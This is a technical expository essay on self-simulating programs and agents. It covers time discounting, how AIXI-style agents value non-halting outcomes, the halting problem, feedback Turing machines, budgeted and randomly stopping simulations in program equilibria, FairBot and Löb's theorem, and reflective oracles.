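A 10-second time limit treats a program that takes 9.9 seconds very differently from one that takes 10.1. Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam avoid this in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) by reducing a player's payoff slightly for every step of computation. Fortnow applied the idea to program games in the same year. If each step reduces the remaining payoff by 0.1%, a payoff of 3 falls to about 1.10 after 1,000 steps and about 0.0001 after 10,000. The payoff approaches 0 as the running time grows, so 0 is the natural value for a program that never halts. Fortnow and Santhanam use the same fact in a proof, treating all sufficiently long computations as if their payoff were 0.

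Discounting payoffs for the time taken can also give an equilibrium to a game that otherwise has none. In the Largest Integer game, the player who names the larger number wins, so without discounting there is no best number to name. With discounting, an equilibrium exists, though both players receive a payoff of 0.

Discounting shrinks losses as well as gains, which is a drawback when payoffs can be negative. A program facing a loss of 5 does better by stalling, and best by looping. The organiser could add a constant to every payoff so that none is negative, but this changes the value of looping relative to the other outcomes.

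### Games played by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write Python programs to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which each program could read its opponent's code. The prompt lists the points for the four pairs of moves and requires the model's function to return one of the two moves, but it sets no score for a function that never returns.

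The programs probably had few opportunities to loop. They inspected their opponent's code most in the first of ten matches, and later relied more on the record of past moves. In another game, where players collect coins on a grid, one program did simulate its opponent, but only one move ahead and with a rule the model had copied from the opponent's previous program. It never ran the opponent's current code, so it couldn't start a regress.

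Glass replaces the programs with strategies in plain English. In each round, a language model reads both players' strategies and decides for one player whether to share a sum of money or take all of it. If the model's reply is malformed, the software prompts it again, up to three times. All 281 recorded rounds ended with a valid decision.

The strategy Mirror shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets Mirror, it is consistent for both to share, and also for both to take. As Glass notes, no finite unwinding of the two strategies selects one of these outcomes. Two programs that ran each other would have the value ⊥, but the language model had to give some answer, and it answered "share" even though the two texts don't determine an answer. In terms of fixed points, the model picked one of the classical solutions, and another model could pick the other without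 misreading either strategy.

### Missing probability

A program that tosses coins may halt on some tosses and loop on others. Suppose an action leads to $100 with probability 0.5, to $20 with probability 0.3, and to an endless loop with probability 0.2. The probabilities of the two payoffs add up to only 0.8. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assigns the missing 0.2 to an extra symbol, ⊥, outside the ordinary outcomes. This brings the total to 1, but an agent still needs to know what ⊥ is worth.

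The question comes up in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI predicts what it will observe next by combining the predictions of a huge class of programs, giving simpler ones more weight. Some of these programs eventually stop producing predictions. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI can't leave them out, and its probabilities add up to less than 1.

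In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. An agent that receives no further observations can't take any further actions. They prove that, under AIXI's usual way of calculating value, death is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and where its reward is always 0. In the example, the action is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = $56.

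In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that failed predictions have much to do with death. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, meaning that it could belong to any of the possible outcomes and the agent doesn't know which. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing 0.2. Wyeth and Hutter value an action by its lowest expected payoff over this set, which they calculate with the Choquet integral. If $20 and $100 are the only possible payoffs, the agent is certain of at least $20 and has at least a 0.5 chance of another $80, so the action is worth $20 + 0.5 × $80 = $60.

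The agent can renormalise by ignoring the runs that never finish and scaling up the other probabilities until they add up to 1. The action is then worth $56 ÷ 0.8 = $70, the average payoff among the runs that halt.

**Bounds.** The agent can report the lowest and highest values consistent with what it knows, rather than a single number. The value is $60 if all the missing probability goes to $20, and $76 if it all goes to $100.

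The last column of the table below shows the results after subtracting $100 from every payoff, so that the possible payoffs are −$80 and $0:

| Reading | Value | Value with payoffs $100 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Death | $56 | −$24 |
| Ignorance, worst case | $60 | −$40 |
| Renormalised | $70 | −$30 |
| Bounds | $60 to $76 | −$40 to −$24 |

These differences can change what the agent does. If the alternative is a sure $58, the agent rejects the risky action only under the death reading. If the alternative is a sure $65, the agent rejects the risky action under the death and ignorance readings but accepts it under renormalisation. The bounds don't settle the choice in that case, because $65 lies between them.

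Lowering every payoff by the same amount should not affect a choice. If every payoff falls by $100, the sure $65 becomes −$35, and the choice stays the same under three of the readings. It reverses under the death reading, because the risky action is now worth −$24, which is better than −$35. Death still has a payoff of 0, which used to be worse than any ordinary outcome and now equals the best one. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are all negative. Giving death an explicit value and shifting it with the other payoffs easily fixes the problem, but someone has to choose that value.

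Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case reading gives the same value as the death reading when the lowest possible reward is 0. In one of their examples the lowest reward is 1, and the worst-case reading is the less pessimistic of the two. At each step, the agent picks 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward. Each time it picks 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always picking 1 is worth 1. Under the death reading, always picking 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent picks 1. Under the worst-case reading, each missing step still counts as a reward of 1. This adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, so the agent picks 2.

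A more serious problem is that renormalising ignores the chance of looping forever. An action that pays $100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loops forever has a renormalised value of $100, so the agent would prefer it to a sure $99. Wyeth and Hutter call renormalising the most common proposal, but say there doesn't seem to be a standard way to redistribute the missing probability. They also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

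The bounds best match how an agent learns about a program. Before it runs any coin tosses, it knows only that the average payoff will be between $20 and $100. Suppose it follows every sequence of tosses for a while and finds runs with total probability 0.3 that pay $100 and runs with total probability 0.1 that pay $20. The bounds are then $44 and $92. As more runs finish, the lower bound can only rise and the upper bound can only fall, until they approach $60 and $76. This resembles Kleene's iteration, with the widest interval playing the role of ⊥. The renormalised value, by contrast, can move in either direction. It is $80 at the intermediate stage and falls to $70, but if the agent had found probability 0.1 for $100 and 0.3 for $20, it would have been $40 and risen to $70.

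The agent never learns that the last 0.2 is permanently missing, because it can't tell runs that never halt from runs that need more time. Martin and colleagues find that AIXI's beliefs about death are similarly one-sided. Each new observation counts against the programs that predicted AIXI would be dead by then, so its estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to 0, whatever the real chance is. It may still assign a high probability of death to actions it hasn't taken.

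### Can a program test for ⊥?

All these payoffs come from outside, from an organiser or a theorist who has decided what a loop is worth. An agent might prefer to deal with the loop itself, by checking whether the predictor will ever return and using a default action if it won't:

```
agent():
    if loops(predictor): return 1
    return predictor()
```

Here loops(p) is supposed to return true if running p would never return a value, and false otherwise. Half of this test is easy to write, since a program can run p and report "it halted" if p halts. That half is monotone because it gives ⊥ for ⊥ and the same report for every ordinary value. The other half isn't monotone, because it must return true on ⊥ and something else on an ordinary value such as 1.

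Monotonicity rules out a test that works from the value of p alone. Might a cleverer test succeed by reading the program's code? Suppose loops() could do that for every program, and consider this one:

```
contrary():
    if loops(contrary): return 1
    while true: continue
```

If loops(contrary) returns true, contrary() returns 1, so it doesn't loop and the test was wrong. If loops(contrary) returns false, contrary() loops forever, so the test was wrong again. Since loops() must be right about every program, it cannot exist. This is the standard proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem.

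A non-monotone test can leave an equation with no solution. The function f for contrary() has f(⊥) = 1 and f(0) = f(1) = ⊥, so no value satisfies x = f(x). The equation for negate() has no classical solution, but ⊥ solves it. Adding a test for ⊥ removes that solution too. Philosophers call the corresponding problem the liar's revenge. Someone who says that the liar sentence has no truth value must then deal with "This sentence is either false or has no truth value", which is true if it has none.

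The agent with the default action fails in a different way. Its function has f(⊥) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2, so the equation has two solutions, 1 and 2. Neither lies below the other, so there is no least solution. Running the agent gives neither solution, because the test for non-termination is wrong whichever answer it returns. If it returns true, the agent returns 1, so the predictor, which runs the agent, terminates and returns 1 as well. If it returns false, the agent runs the predictor, which runs the agent, which gets the same answer from the test and runs the predictor again, without end.

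A time limit avoids the contradiction, since a program can always answer "has p returned within 1,000 steps?" But the answer depends on p's running time rather than its value, so two programs that both return 1 get different verdicts if one takes 900 steps and the other 1,100. No program can calculate, from the text of every p, a number of steps within which p will halt if it ever does, because otherwise we could run p for that many steps and solve the halting problem.

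### Feedback machines

A halting oracle covers only ordinary programs, not programs that consult it, so contrary() is outside its scope and no contradiction arises. But the agents here are in the same position as contrary(), because each needs an answer about a program that depends on the agent's output.

Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Robert Lubarsky removed this restriction with feedback Turing machines, which *A Turing machine model for Kleene Type 2 recursion* (2026) summarises. A feedback machine can query an oracle about whether a given computation converges (halts) or diverges (runs forever), and that computation may be another feedback machine that makes such queries. Each query starts a subcomputation, whose own queries start further subcomputations, forming a tree. The oracle's answers rest on subcomputations that either make no queries or make only queries that already have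 answers. A computation succeeds only if its tree is well-founded, which means that no path down the tree is infinite.

These machines can do things that an ordinary halting oracle can't. One example is the test H, which checks whether a function has a value at every whole number from 0 up. To apply it to an ordinary program P, a feedback machine first uses P's code to write a search program, which checks whether P halts on 0, then on 1, then on 2, and stops at the first input on which P doesn't halt. The machine then checks whether the search program converges. If the search diverges, P halts on every input. An ordinary oracle can determine whether P halts on each input, but not whether the search program converges, because the search program itself uses the oracle. In *Feedback computability on Cantor space* (2017), Ackerman, Freer and Lubarsky show that feedback machines can also carry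 out certain computations that continue past an infinite run of steps, as Kripke's construction for truth does.

For the looping agents, the result depends largely on which program makes the query. The agent that follows the prediction and the predictor that runs it only run each other and make no queries themselves, so a feedback machine that queries whether they halt gets the answer "diverges". A tournament organiser with such a machine could score every loop of this kind without a time limit.

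The agent with the default action gets no answer. It queries the oracle about the predictor, which runs the agent, which makes the same query, and so on without end. The oracle can't answer any of these queries, because each answer would depend on the next. Ackerman, Freer and Lubarsky call this state "freezing". Contrary() freezes too, since it queries the oracle about itself. It neither returns 1 nor reaches its loop, so the contradiction disappears. Freezing also spreads, because any machine that queries the oracle about a frozen computation gets no answer and freezes as well.

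A frozen computation still has a partial history. *Well-founded Iterations of Infinite Time Turing Machines* (2015) observes that everything the computation does before the query that freezes it is well defined. Its subcomputations also run normally until each makes a query that freezes it.

In the information order, feedback turns divergence into an ordinary answer and puts a new undefined value underneath. For an agent that chooses between 1 and 2, the flat domain becomes:

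```
  1     2     "diverges"
   \    |    /
     freezes
```

A machine can act on the answer "diverges" as it would on 1 or 2, for example by taking a default action, but it can't act on freezing. Suppose machines could also query whether a computation freezes. A program could then make that query about itself, return 1 if the answer is yes, and otherwise query whether it converges. Either answer to the first query would be wrong, because the program returns 1 after a yes and freezes after a no, when its second query starts an infinite path. *Well-founded Iterations of Infinite Time Turing Machines* uses a diagonal argument of this kind to prove that no feedback infinite time Turing machine can decide which of these machines freeze. A stronger oracle could decide this for the original machines, but machines that query the stronger oracle about one another would have an undefined state of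 their own.

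## Can self-simulation be repaired so that it returns an answer?

No algorithm can identify every program that loops, but a programmer who knows that two programs will run each other can rewrite them so that the loop ends or never starts. Any such repair replaces the equation x = f(x) with a different one. Copy and negate are good test cases because x = x has two classical solutions and x = not x has none.

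### A step budget with a default answer

The simplest repair gives each call a budget, passes one unit less to the call inside it, and returns a default answer when nothing is left:

```
copy(k):
    if k == 0: return 0
    return copy(k - 1)

negate(k):
    if k == 0: return 0
    return 1 - negate(k - 1)
```

The single unknown x becomes a sequence x₀ = d, x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁), and so on, where d is the default. Each variable depends only on the one before it, so the equations have exactly one solution. Copy(k) returns the default for every budget. Negate(k) returns 0 if the budget is even and 1 if it is odd, so raising the budget from 1,000 to 1,001 changes the answer from 0 to 1.

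Kleene's iteration applies f in the same way but starts from ⊥ instead of d. Since ⊥ ⊑ d, monotonicity implies that each term of the new sequence agrees with Kleene's wherever Kleene's has an ordinary value. A budget therefore never changes an answer that the original program would have reached within that budget. Factorial(3) nests four calls, so it returns 6 with any budget of four or more. But where the original program loops, the answer is computed from the default. If the default is 1, factorial(−1) returns 24 with a budget of four and −120 with a budget of five, and neither result shows that the budget ran out.

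In Newcomb's problem, a budget can also make the prediction differ from the act. Suppose Marion, who defies the prediction, takes one box by default, so she takes one box if her budget is even and both if it is odd. If world() and the predictor both run her with a budget of 10, she gets $1,000,000, and if they both use 11, she gets $1,000. But if running the predictor uses one unit, the predictor runs Marion with one unit less than world() does. With 11 units in world(), she takes both boxes after a prediction of one, and gets $1,001,000. With 10, she takes one box after a prediction of two, and gets nothing. The two calls to the agent had to agree only because they were identical, and now their inputs differ.

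A programmer could instead allow every simulation the same 1,000 steps. The simulated copy then starts its own 1,000-step simulation, which it can't finish within its 1,000 steps. The outer program always cuts it off, uses the default d, and returns f(d). Copy returns d and negate returns 1 − d, whatever the limit is. The answer no longer alternates, but the simulation contributes nothing to it.

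In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can exploit a budget it can read. For example, a copier that cooperates by default might face an opponent that defects if its budget is full and cooperates otherwise. The copier runs the opponent with a reduced budget, so the simulated opponent cooperates and the copier does the same. In the real game the opponent has its full budget, so it defects and gets 5 while the copier gets 0.

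### Stopping at random

A random stopping point removes the information that this opponent used. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result:

```
grounded(opponent):
    with probability ε: return cooperate
    return opponent(grounded)
```

Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* explains, for a later version, that a simulated program can't tell how many simulations enclose it, just as players in a game that may end after any round can't tell which round is the last.

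Let c be the probability that the program cooperates with its own copy. It cooperates at once with probability ε, and otherwise does whatever the copy does, so

c = ε + (1 − ε)c

To solve this from below, we start with c = 0, meaning that no run has produced an answer yet, and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The first step gives ε, the second gives ε + (1 − ε)ε, and after n steps the value is

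cₙ = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For any ε above 0, this approaches 1, which is also the only solution, because the probability d of defecting satisfies d = (1 − ε)d and so must be 0. The two programs therefore cooperate with probability 1, even though each rarely cooperates unconditionally.

At ε = 0 the equations become c = c and d = d. Every step of the iteration gives 0 for both, so in the least solution the program loops with probability 1. The probability of cooperation is therefore 1 for every positive ε but 0 at ε = 0.

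On a graph, the solutions are the points where the line y = ε + (1 − ε)c meets the diagonal y = c. When ε is positive, the line is flatter than the diagonal and meets it only at c = 1. As ε shrinks, the line turns towards the diagonal, but they still meet only there. At ε = 0 the two lines coincide, so every value of c is a solution and the least solution drops from 1 to 0.

For the running programs, what changes gradually is the wait. The chain of simulations must reach some call that stops at random, and this takes longer as ε shrinks:

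| ε | Average number of simulations | Steps until cₙ reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 4,603 |
| 0 | endless | never |

For any fixed number of steps, cₙ falls smoothly to 0 as ε does. The jump appears only because we let the program run for as long as it needs before we shrink ε.

The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, and Filan objected to Oesterheld that most of this computation achieves nothing. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the depth of the chain at random in one step, and then detect that the programs would only pass "cooperate" back up the chain unchanged.

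A larger ε saves time but makes the program easier to exploit. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that defects with a small probability q gains about 2q, because a lone defector gets 5 instead of 3. It loses about 3(1 − ε)q, because the program copies most of those defections, usually leaving the opponent as a lone cooperator with 0 instead of 3. The opponent therefore doesn't benefit from defecting if ε is at most 1/3. This limit depends on the game. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game where a lone defector gets 4 and two such programs form an equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3.

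With random stopping, the outcome depends on the default just as much as it does with a budget. If the program defected with probability ε instead of cooperating, two copies would always defect. If it tossed a fair coin when it stopped, each copy would cooperate half the time. All these outcomes satisfy the original equation c = c, and the default determines which one occurs.

Negate behaves differently, because random stopping averages over odd and even depths. Suppose it returns 1 with probability ε and otherwise returns the opposite of its own output. The probability x of returning 1 satisfies x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x), so x = 1/(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1 this is about 0.53, and it approaches 1/2 as ε shrinks. With this repair, Marion takes one box about half the time. A predictor that runs her code with its own coin tosses is right about half the time. The four cells of the payoff table are therefore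 almost equally likely, and she averages about $500,500.

### When one run needs two simulations

A player with two opponents may need to simulate both. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a three-player example. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected first, or may be punishing a defection by player 3, so player 1 doesn't know which of them to punish.

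Simulating both opponents makes the loop much harder to stop. Let t be the probability that a program halts if it stops at once with probability ε and otherwise runs two simulations, each of which behaves the same way with its own coin tosses. It needs both to halt, so

t = ε + (1 − ε)t²

The two solutions are t = 1 and t = ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, the iteration from 0 gives 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107, and so on, and approaches 1/9, or about 0.11. The program's halting probability is the least solution, as it is for any recursive program, so the program runs forever with a probability of about 0.89. The other solution, t = 1, is also consistent, since if every simulation were certain to halt, the program would be too.

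The smaller of the two solutions depends on ε as follows:

| ε | Chance of halting, one simulation | Chance of halting, two simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two simulations, the chance of halting falls gradually to 0, without a jump at ε = 0. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, so unfinished simulations tend to accumulate faster than random stopping removes them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that a program of this kind may fail to halt whenever it directly starts more than one simulation on average. If it starts exactly one on average, it still halts with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite.

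The paper restores halting by making the simulations stop together. All the programs read the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, and this count is called T.

1. If T = 0, the program chooses its action without simulating anyone.
2. Otherwise, it runs all the players' programs, including its own, on shortened copies of the list, with between 1 and T numbers removed from the front.
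3. It then chooses its action in response to everything they did.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.52, 0.31, 0.07. The first number below 0.1 is the third, so T = 2. The program runs every player on the list that begins 0.31, 0.07, where T = 1, and on the list that begins 0.07, where T = 0. Every simulation has a smaller T than the program that started it, so no chain is longer than the original T. The process could run forever only if the list contained no number below ε, which has probability 0. If one simulation at a given level halts, they all do, so the chance that both halt is t instead of t². The equation is then t = ε + (1 − ε)t again, and its only solution is 1.

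Halting with probability 1 doesn't guarantee a reasonable running time. With three players and T = 9 (the average when ε = 0.1), a program that starts every simulation afresh causes 4⁹ = 262,144 runs in all. Nearly all of these repeat earlier runs, so a program that stores and reuses results needs only 28. The paper proves that without storage the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have ε below 1/2. With storage, it grows no faster than a power of 1/ε, provided the rule for choosing an action is fast.

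The programs halt even without a common list of random numbers, because each can pass shortened copies of its own private list to the programs it simulates. But a common list lets them enforce more outcomes. In one of the paper's games, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally, but each is tempted to run off with more. Programs that work by simulation alone can make the equal split an equilibrium only if they share random numbers.

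### Proving instead of running

A program can also avoid the regress by looking for a proof of what its opponent does, without running it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the simplest such program FairBot and credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that it cooperates with itself:

```
fairbot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(fairbot) returns cooperate": return cooperate
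    return defect
```

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express facts about programs because a number can encode a program's text.

When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let c stand for "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and □c for "PA proves c". Copy's equation was c = c, and FairBot's is c = □c. The argument that it cooperates depends on Löb's theorem (1955), by which PA proves a sentence A whenever it proves □A → A.

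1. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof of c. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves □c → c.
2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves c.
3. The proof that FairBot searches for therefore exists. FairBot finds it and cooperates.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument in showing that two FairBots form an equilibrium.

The second step depends on a strong premise, □A → A. PA can't prove this for every sentence A, even though whatever PA proves is surely true. FairBot's code supplies the premise for one particular sentence by making that sentence true if PA proves it.

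Löb's theorem has a short proof that uses a sentence L equivalent to "if PA proves L, then A". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can contain its own source code.

1. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves □L → A, which is equivalent to L. PA can also check the proof of L, so it proves □L. Putting these together, PA proves A.
2. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves □L → □A.
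3. By assumption, PA proves □A → A. So it proves □L → A.
4. This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
5. By step 1, PA proves A.

The result doesn't depend on the two FairBots having the same text. Let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does. Their code gives □A → B and □B → A. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each part, so both programs cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". Barasz and colleagues point out that the two programs can even be written in different programming languages.

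### Why a guarded equation has one solution

An equation is guarded if the unknown appears on the right-hand side only inside a □. Barasz and colleagues use the theorem from provability logic, the logic of □, that any two sentences satisfying the same guarded equation are provably equivalent. Copy's equation, c = c, is unguarded because it has no □, and every sentence satisfies it.

Logicians can solve a guarded equation level by level, starting from level 0. □A is true at a level if A is true at every lower level. Nothing is below level 0, so □A is true there. At each later level, the right-hand side depends only on values from lower levels. The □ works like the n − 1 in factorial's recursive call, and level 0 is the base case. For c = c, the value at each level depends on itself, so the equation doesn't determine it.

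The table shows the values for four rules that an agent could apply to its own cooperation. Assuming that PA proves only true sentences, the agent's action is the value that the rule's row settles on, where 1 means that it cooperates. For PA to prove that the agent cooperates, every entry in the row must be 1.

| The agent cooperates ... | Equation | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Action |
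|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| if it provably cooperates | c = □c | 1 | 1 | 1 | cooperate |
| unless it provably defects | c = not □(not c) | 0 | 0 | 0 | defect |
| unless it provably cooperates | c = not □c | 0 | 1 | 1 | cooperate |
| if it provably defects | c = □(not c) | 1 | 0 | 0 | defect |

The first two rules are guarded versions of copy and the last two are guarded versions of negate. Each equation has one solution, but the two versions of copy lead to opposite actions, and so do the two versions of negate. Oesterheld made a similar point to Filan about FairBot. Logic doesn't distinguish cooperation from defection, so if we swap the two labels in FairBot's code, two copies of the new program prove that they will defect, and then they defect. Copy's equation left the action open, and now the action depends on which sentence the program tries to prove.

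Negate gets an answer because a search for a proof can fail. A predictor that returns 0 or 1 is wrong about negate either way. In the third row, the agent cooperates but PA never proves that it does, so the agent has no prediction to contradict. The sentence c in this row is Gödel's example of a true sentence that PA can't prove.

### Searching for proofs with a limit

These rules are not yet programs. An agent following the third rule would have to check infinitely many proofs before concluding that none shows it cooperating. Oesterheld notes that FairBot has the same problem in general, because no algorithm decides which sentences PA can prove. Against a program that always defects, a FairBot with no limit on its search would never reach its last line.

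The usual solution is to search only proofs up to some fixed length, such as a million characters, and defect if none of them proves that the opponent cooperates. The length limit is again a budget, and defection is the default. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches. Two limited FairBots still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. If a limit is too low, FairBot misses the proof and defects. Unlike negate(k), FairBot doesn't alternate as the limit rises, because a longer search still includes any proof of cooperation that a shorter one found.

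FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. To do better, it would have to determine whether the opponent would still cooperate if FairBot defected. Oesterheld told Filan that this is a "weird counterfactual", because it supposes something about a program's output that may be false. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem with a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second test replaces PrudentBot's whole code with another program's, so it doesn't require supposing that a program returns an output it doesn't return. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

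PrudentBot's second test needs stronger axioms than its first. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, so showing that no such proof exists requires showing that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds it as an axiom for the second test.

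Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that a program that searches for proofs can cooperate with one that simulates its opponent. Suppose FairBot plays the program that stops at random. If PA proves that the random program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the random program, whether it stops early or copies. PA can verify both steps, so Löb's theorem applies and both cooperate. The argument works for any stopping probability ε, including 0, where the program is a plain copier. A plain copier loops against another copier but cooperates with a FairBot whose search limit is high enough, so only one of the two programs needs the repair.

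Proofs about complicated programs are hard to find. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, although another program can still run the network. Filan suggests reading the theorems more loosely, as a model of players who have good reasons for their beliefs about each other, whether or not those reasons are exact proofs. It is less clear whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

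### Oracles that answer at random

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Fallenstein and colleagues let a program M query the oracle on whether some program, possibly M itself, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which lets it handle negate.

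Suppose negate queries the oracle about whether negate itself returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, negate returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must answer yes, so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must answer no, so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, which is also a contradiction.
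- If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer either way, and q = 1/2 is consistent.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this question with a fair coin toss, so negate returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Copy asks the same question about itself and returns 1 if the answer is yes, so it returns 1 with probability q, the probability that the oracle answers yes. Depending on the oracle, q can be 0, 1/2 or 1.

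Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. Game theorists use Kakutani's theorem to prove that equilibria exist. It requires a continuous range of values, such as the probabilities from 0 to 1, instead of the information order that Kleene's theorem requires. Swapping 0 and 1 on that range leaves 1/2 unchanged, so negate gains a solution. But Kakutani's theorem guarantees only that at least one solution exists, without identifying one or giving a procedure for reaching it.

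An agent can use the oracle to find its best response. It asks which action has the higher expected payoff, given everything the other programs do, and takes that action. One question replaces the simulation, so the agent halts and a predictor can safely run it. In the four games from earlier, assuming that the predictor runs the agent with independent calls to the oracle, the results are:

| Game | What the agent does |
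|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | defects |
| Matching the prediction | opens box 1, or box 2, or either with probability 1/2 |
| Death in Damascus | stays with probability 0.5005 |

The agent now has an answer in every game, but it still two-boxes, like the generous agent. In Death in Damascus, it reaches the same probability as the man who gradually adjusts his beliefs. In the matching game, an oracle that randomises lowers the agent's average winnings from $100 to $50, because the prediction then matches its choice only half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the agents' answer therefore depends on the oracle.

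### Filling in the missing probability

The versions of copy and negate that consult the oracle always halt. The original programs, which run themselves, still loop, but an oracle can answer questions about them too. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles satisfy a stronger condition, under which the oracle treats each program M as returning 1 with a definite probability. That probability must be at least the chance that M returns 1 and at most the chance that M doesn't return 0. For a program that never halts, those limits are 0 and 1, so the oracle can use any probability.

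Wyeth and colleagues describe this as redistributing the probability of not halting among the ordinary outputs, and extend the construction from two possible outputs to any finite number. The earlier action pays $100 with probability 0.5, pays $20 with probability 0.3 and otherwise loops. An oracle may give the $100 any probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and the rest to the $20, so the expected payoff stays within the earlier bounds of $60 and $76. The oracle fixes one value within those bounds, but nothing about the action explains why it is that value.

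The value can also depend on the program's code. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle may redistribute the missing probability differently for two programs that have the same chances of returning each output. For example, copy() and negate() both have the value ⊥, but an oracle could treat one as returning 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.8.

No ordinary program can replace a reflective oracle, even if it tosses coins. If one could, a second program could estimate, to within 0.1, the chance that the first answers yes to the question "does the second program return 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" The second program could then return 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If it returns 0, the correct answer is no, so the estimate must be at most 0.1, but then the program would return 1. If it returns 1, the correct answer is yes, so the estimate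 must be at least 0.9, but then the program would return 0.

Wyeth and colleagues show, however, that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the oracle's probabilities but cannot determine how close they are. This difficulty disappears if the programs can ask only finitely many different questions and there is a fixed limit on how often each program asks. In this case, Fallenstein and colleagues turn the questions into players in a finite game, and any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of that game also finds suitable answers.

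Recent work uses reflective oracles for agents that have to learn about each other. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy as well as the best responses to reasonable beliefs about that class. Each player can then start with beliefs that don't rule out what the others do. Even if the players don't know the rules of the game or each other's strategies, their play approaches an equilibrium if each repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies reflective oracles to agents that are part of the world they predict, and adds a variant called a reflective universal inductor.

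These results assume that all the players consult the same oracle. In the matching game, one reflective oracle can lead the agent to open box 1 and another to open box 2. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's code with the first oracle, while the agent uses the second. Then the predictor puts the $100 in box 1, and the agent opens box 2 and gets nothing.
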